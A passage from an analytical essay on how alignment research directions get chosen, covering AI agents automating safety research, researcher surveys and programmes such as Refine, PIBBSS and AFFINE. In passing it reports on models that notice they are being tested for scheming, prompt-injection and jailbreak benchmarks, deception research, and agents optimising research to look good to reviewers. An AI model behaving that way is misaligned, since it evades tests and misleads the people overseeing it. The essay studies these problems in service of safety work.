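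Rewarding agents for research that looks good to human reviewers will train out the errors those reviewers notice and leave the rest. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. As agents produce more research, people will have less time to check each piece.

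Combining results creates a separate problem, even when each result is sound. Suppose someone initially thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then reads ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe. If the papers are independent, the odds that the system is safe rise to 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same untested assumption and together count as only one piece of evidence, the odds are 2 to 1, and the chance that it is unsafe is 33%. Copies of one model share their training and may well share their assumptions, so their agreement could add little evidence.

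When Wen and colleagues ran nine copies of one model without giving them research directions, the copies settled on similar ideas. If copies of that model also judged which results looked promising, they might overlook the same alternatives both when proposing ideas and when reviewing them. People in a field share assumptions too, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains undetected errors. They argue on general grounds that agents' errors are harder to find, but they have not measured this.

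Bowkis and colleagues' concern grows as agents take over more of the work. At present, people set the targets and agents optimise against them. Later, agents might invent the metrics and propose new approaches, and a hidden flaw in a metric would then affect all the research that relied on it. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to the harder ones, but nobody can confirm that it has without a way to judge the harder tasks. The other is scalable oversight, which would break a hard judgment into easier ones, but existing versions have no good way to recombine uncertain judgments that depend on one another.

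Chen and colleagues reply that their own tasks are comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In another version of the paper, with the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), they instead attribute the decision to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The second wording is more accurate, because some of the benchmarks rely on a language model's judgment and fallible people decided which benchmarks to trust.

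The reply has some merit, since Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. One of their experiments shows how much depends on the human decision. A team that optimised against a single prompt-injection benchmark closed 71% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, its winning method closed 2% of one gap and made the model worse on the other. Three more teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods also brought almost no average improvement on the others. Using several benchmarks at once helps, provided they don't all have the same flaw.

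Anthropic hopes that progress on weak-to-strong supervision will eventually help with fuzzier tasks, such as scoping research projects. People's imperfect judgments about projects would serve as the weak teacher's labels. This would be a direct way to develop agents that choose research directions well. But calculating a PGR requires correct answers, and nobody has a set of correctly scoped alignment projects. The drop from 0.97 on chat to 0.47 on code also suggests that a method may not work on a very different task.

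### The problems people chose

People chose the problems and benchmarks in both experiments, so neither tests the choice of an agenda. Anthropic says it picked weak-to-strong supervision partly because the problem is unusually well suited to automation. Chen and colleagues picked failures that were already widely studied and that a deployed model could plausibly show. The agents could switch from one kind of training to another, but they could not decide that the deception benchmarks measured the wrong thing or that the money should go to agent foundations.

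This kind of automation is also applied first to problems that are not neglected. A failure usually gets a benchmark after people have studied it, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is too new or too rare to have one. Automation could therefore add the most work to agendas that already receive a lot.

That might still help neglected agendas indirectly. In the earlier formula, one more researcher adds about *k*/*R* to an agenda's progress. If agents do the work of another 100 people on an agenda that already has 100, *R* doubles and an extra person there adds half as much. Agendas that agents cannot work on then become relatively more attractive to people. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that handing well-specified problems to agents would free researchers for vaguer and riskier ones. This calculation applies if agents replace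 human work. If they mostly make it more productive, for instance because every good benchmark leads to a hundred experiments, people who can design benchmarks may contribute more to the popular agendas than before.

Two proposals come closer to testing whether agents can choose problems. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast which new or rare failures the next generation of AI systems will have, using what developers knew about earlier generations. Researchers could score the forecasts once those systems arrived. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from a completed research project and measuring how well they continue it. One could cut off the record just before the original team chose a direction, and ask the agent and a group of researchers to choose for themselves. The full record would include results only for the direction the team chose,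 but agents could now try the other options if the projects were small.

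## Programmes and surveys that looked for neglected alignment directions

Anthropic's agents worked on problems that people had chosen. Several groups have asked alignment researchers whether people are choosing from a wide enough range of problems, and a few have run programmes to widen that range.

### What researchers think is missing

In 2024 AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the researchers generally did not think current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. They also doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment before somebody builds AI with human-level general ability. In written answers, some described the field as small, insular and overly influenced by a few people.

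AE Studio recruited respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum and offering to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. One reader, who had abandoned the survey because of its length, expected the people who finished it to be junior and less involved in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. But only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, so the reader was partly right.

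AE Studio also has an interest in the result, which it openly acknowledges, because it looks for neglected approaches itself and treats the answers as support for doing so. But the question was likely to get answers that favoured its view, since few people in a young field would claim that the field already covers most of what might work.

The same researchers were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations, which test what models can and will do. They were least enthusiastic about theory, where AE Studio thinks its neglected approaches would mostly belong. AE Studio suspects that people prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. It's also possible that respondents considered theory and found it less promising, or wanted somebody else to do it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and only AE Studio's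 supports moving people into theory.

### Newer surveys and maps

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate 105 areas of technical research from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. An area was important if solving it would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. They multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a "promise" score.

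Six of the ten most promising areas involved better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and practical work generally scored higher than theory. Eight areas scored well on importance but not on tractability at that scale. They included eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows even when it has reasons not to). A funder who can wait ten years for results might start with those eight, because funders who want results within two years will tend to skip them.

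The survey did not ask about neglectedness directly. The tractability question partly covers it, because extra work tends to achieve less in areas that already get a lot of attention. But the sampling works against neglected areas. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written the papers used to illustrate each area, and encouraged them to rate only what they knew. Of 515 people invited, 53 responded, so an area got about five ratings on average. All three people who rated the importance of the top-ranked area, on how abilities emerge as models grow, gave it the maximum score. Areas with two or fewer ratings on either question were dropped, which is statistically reasonable but tends to remove areas where hardly anyone works.

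Fifty-two of 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. *Peregrine Report 2025* collected 208 project proposals from interviews with experts, ranging from technical alignment to crisis preparation. So the field does not seem short of candidate directions, although both lists contain only ones that somebody had already thought of.

Headcounts give a different view of which directions are neglected. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the organisations that work mainly on interpretability have 122 full-time equivalents in total, and those still active in agent foundations have 8. These totals are rough because each organisation is assigned to only one category, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic are classed as interpretability researchers. The analysis also lists one organisation twice and omits AE Studio, which has an estimated 15 people working on alignment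 according to Arb Research's catalogue, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*.

The definition of alignment can change such a count far more than these errors do. In June 2026, *PSA* argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Its two authors could name only one small research centre, parts of Google DeepMind, a new organisation and some scattered individuals. A commenter who also counted scalable oversight, interpretability and research on honesty put the number at a few hundred people. The authors later called their original title unnecessarily provocative.

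Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched the new organisation, Resolution, that month under the name Sequent. They believe that most safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. They plan to pursue a portfolio of approaches that rely more on theory, including debate, learning theory and game theory, and to give the director of each considerable freedom. They have an interest in this view because they are trying to raise at least $100 million to address the problem, but it matches AE Studio's finding. If Resolution reaches its target of 40 to 80 people by 2028, a map from 2025 will be a poor guide to which theoretical work is neglected.

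### Refine

From August to October 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture ran a programme called Refine, the closest thing to a field trial of generating new agendas. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argues that most training programmes pair a newcomer with an established researcher, who passes on a way of seeing the problem along with the skills, and that this makes it hard for the newcomer to explore a very different approach. Refine's five participants instead worked with one generalist mentor, the programme's organiser, who was supposed to see merits and faults in almost any approach.

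They spent two weeks reading and discussing the history and philosophy of science and how they apply to alignment. For the next ten weeks, each participant repeated a cycle:

1. Develop an idea.
2. Discuss its assumptions, its useful parts and its failings with the mentor.
3. If the idea still looks worth extending, work on the questions that the discussion raised.
4. If it does not, write it up and start on a new one.

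The last step leaves other researchers a useful record of rejected ideas.

Refine aimed to produce researchers with "their own radically different agendas". In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, the organiser judges that none of the five participants had developed one. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still working out an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

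He blamed the way he had run the programme. He had advertised on websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that already supply many alignment researchers. The applicants were therefore similar in many ways, and there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant also fell short in at least one quality that independent researchers need, such as the ability to generate their own ideas or cope with the insecurity of working alone. He thought the programme should have started with an overview of existing research and more effort to find flaws in participants' models of the problem.

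These explanations are plausible, but the last remedy, a thorough introduction to existing research, conflicts with Refine's purpose. It would help participants avoid old mistakes, but it would also expose them to the assumptions the programme was designed to keep from them, and nobody knows how much exposure is best.

Five people are also too few to show that the approach fails. If each participant had a 5% chance of founding a radically different agenda, which would be a remarkable success rate, there would still be a 77% chance that none of them did. Even at 20% each, that chance would be about a third.

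In a later online discussion, one commenter thought it harsh to judge Refine only by whether it produced new directions, because even a well-run programme would rarely produce one and its successes would usually be variations on existing approaches. The commenter agreed that three months was too short. Another suggested asking established researchers whether the participants seemed to be on their way to promising directions.

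The results were better by that standard. Several alignment researchers told the organiser that participants understood the problem deeply. However, he also received negative comments, and some participants had worked on alignment before. The participants published about 25 posts, and all five said the programme had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

The organiser also came to doubt the programme's goal. He argued that training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation of researchers. That approach may be right if there are decades left, or if one has no ideas of one's own. He thought time might be short and he had a plan he wanted to pursue, so Conjecture did not schedule another cohort. His argument applies equally to filling in a morphological box without any view of what a solution would have to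 achieve.

### AE Studio's search for neglected approaches

AE Studio looks for neglected ideas rather than unusual people. It began with a list of ten ideas it considered plausible, underexplored and suited to its experience with neuroscience and machine learning, and invited outsiders to submit more. The ten included using brain signals as feedback for training AI systems, copying the mechanisms that make people cooperative, and lobbying governments to fund alignment research. The team drew up the list using its own judgment, without a formal method of generating ideas.

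The case for the programme rests on a calculation. If 100 neglected approaches each have an independent 1% chance of being crucial, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one of them is. The arithmetic is correct, but the 1% is a guess, and at 0.1% the result falls to about 10%. The calculation also assumes that somebody pursues all 100. If AE Studio's 15 people worked in teams of three, they could try five approaches at a time, with about a 5% chance that at least one was crucial, even if the 1% guess is right. That might still be a good use of 15 people, provided they could recognise a crucial approach when they tried it.

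According to the catalogue entry, the programme now chooses directions by building prototypes and looking for "negative alignment taxes". An alignment tax is the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer, so a method with a negative tax makes the system both safer and more capable. Companies would be glad to adopt such a method, and a small team can measure its effect on capability fairly easily. But companies also have good reasons to look for these methods, so they may not stay neglected for long. Choosing this way also rules out any approach that makes systems safer by limiting what they can do.

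The programme's best example of an unusual idea is self-other overlap. Human empathy seems to involve representing someone else's experience partly the way we represent our own. The technique adds a training objective that makes a model's internal representations of itself and of others more alike. This is meant to make deception harder, since a deceiver has to keep its own knowledge and aims separate from what it wants someone else to believe.

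The catalogue lists a paper on the technique, *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, among the programme's outputs. The work shows that the programme can turn an idea from neuroscience into a training method for language models. Even a large drop in deception would not show whether a much more capable model could learn to deceive people despite the overlap. Judging AE Studio's way of choosing directions would also require knowing how many of its other ideas failed, and how its successes compare with those of 15 people working on popular agendas.

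### Outsiders and new framings

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruited from other disciplines, as Refine's organiser wished he had done. Its first fellowship, in 2022, brought in neuroscientists, physicists, biologists, philosophers and economists. Publication records offer some support for recruiting outsiders.

AFFINE held its first seminar in 2026 to look for new ways to frame the alignment problem. Its organisers argue that AI systems are improving fastest on well-specified problems, so the scarce human skill will be finding the right questions. They told participants not to attempt experimental work or anything they could make much progress on within a month. Participants used an app to offer one another lessons on topics they understood.

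| | Refine | PIBBSS, first fellowship | AFFINE, first seminar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Length | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 1 month |
| Main source of guidance | One generalist mentor | 14 alignment researchers | Other participants, with mentors |
| Organisers' assessment | None had a radically different agenda | 6 to 10 made interesting progress on promising research | No measure of output |

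Refine's organiser used a much higher standard for success than PIBBSS did, so the last row does not show that PIBBSS succeeded where Refine failed. Two of Refine's participants were pursuing research ideas of their own, and PIBBSS might well have counted them as making interesting progress.

PIBBSS reported that its fellows produced too little that other researchers could read, partly because academic incentives led them to aim for papers instead of quick posts. Like Refine, it had trouble attracting people from the social sciences, especially legal and political theorists. It had the most difficulty connecting other disciplines to work on current AI models, which required new concepts and more knowledge of machine learning than many fellows had. An outsider may therefore see a direction that insiders miss, but need more than 12 weeks to express it in a form insiders can use.

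AFFINE deliberately did not measure output. Its organisers believe that funding and status reward work that is easy to explain and finish, which pushes newcomers away from foundational questions. The experiment by Si and colleagues gives some support to this worry, because a model trained on measured results began producing simple, similar ideas. At first, AFFINE's participants did not believe that nobody would judge them, and they tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted.

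Afterwards, participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. People can enjoy a month of conversation and feel they understand a problem better without getting closer to solving it, so these ratings don't show whether the seminar led to useful research. The organisers could find out more, without putting pressure on anyone, by checking after three years what the participants were working on and asking outside researchers whether any of it was new and worthwhile.

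### Directions that people ignore for good reason

A direction may have few people working on it because others found that it would not work, in which case a programme that pursues it wastes some time and money. The more serious objection is that some neglected directions would do harm if they succeeded. Critics of AE Studio's original list pointed out that the usual criteria (how large, solvable and neglected a problem is) omit this possibility. For example, a system that learns from brain signals might learn to produce the right signals in people instead of doing what they want.

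This matters most for small agendas, since an extra researcher adds about *k*/*R* in the earlier formula. If *k* is negative because the work makes AI more dangerous, the first few researchers do the most damage, so neglectedness makes joining worse.

Independent judgment can also select for bad ideas. Suppose ten groups each consider a harmful project, and each has a 16% chance of mistakenly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%. The project may look neglected to that group because other groups correctly turned it down.

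AE Studio accepts that its ideas carry risks and says any alignment agenda without a convincing plan for avoiding such risks should be dropped. It also argues that companies are advancing AI so fast that a small team's accidental contribution to that progress would hardly matter. The researchers it surveyed generally rejected the view that nobody should do alignment research that might advance capabilities.

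This reply works for a small improvement to language models, which somebody else would probably find within months, but it works less well for a neglected direction. If so few people work on something that a small team could do a lot of good, the same team could also do a lot of harm. AE Studio can't claim that an idea has this potential for good and dismiss the potential for harm without explaining why that idea is more likely to help.

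Popular agendas can also carry risks. Some critics think interpretability could speed up the development of dangerous systems, and many more people work on it than on neglected directions, so any such effect could be larger.

The best way to tell these cases apart is to find out why so few people work on a direction. If the tools are new, or if training programmes send everybody elsewhere, the small number is weak evidence against it. In a comment on AE Studio's survey, a representative of MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, said that funders seemed to set a high bar for speculative work on new paradigms. That would also keep some good directions small. If several people tried the direction and gave up, or declined to publish because they thought it dangerous, anyone planning to take it up should hear their reasons first.

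### Programmes without comparison groups

Reports such as these can show that something is possible. PIBBSS showed that neuroscientists and philosophers will spend a summer on alignment if they are paid, and that some of them produce work that alignment researchers find interesting. The reports can also reveal practical faults, even without a control group. Refine's organiser, for example, noticed that advertising in two communities had brought him people from those communities.

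Participants' later work can't show how much difference a programme made. Two of Refine's five participants already knew the field well, and two more had thought about alignment a great deal on their own, so some of their later work would have happened anyway. New agendas also appear without such programmes. Arb Research lists one that began with the discovery that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more generally. Other researchers quickly followed it up. If one of the discoverers had attended a programme for original thinkers the year before, its organisers could easily have counted the agenda as their success.

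A programme with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and follow both those admitted and those turned away for several years. If 20% of those admitted and 5% of those turned away eventually started an agenda that independent judges considered new and promising, the organisers would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 places a year, PIBBSS would need four years of admissions to reach that number, plus time for the agendas to develop.

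Such a trial would test the methods of Zwicky and Altshuller only if it included them. The main accounts of PIBBSS and AFFINE do not mention a morphological box or TRIZ. Refine's published plan contains neither, so its result is not evidence against either method. The result does suggest that people can spend ten weeks generating ideas and receiving criticism, far longer than any of the experiments on design methods lasted, and still return to variations on what the field already does.
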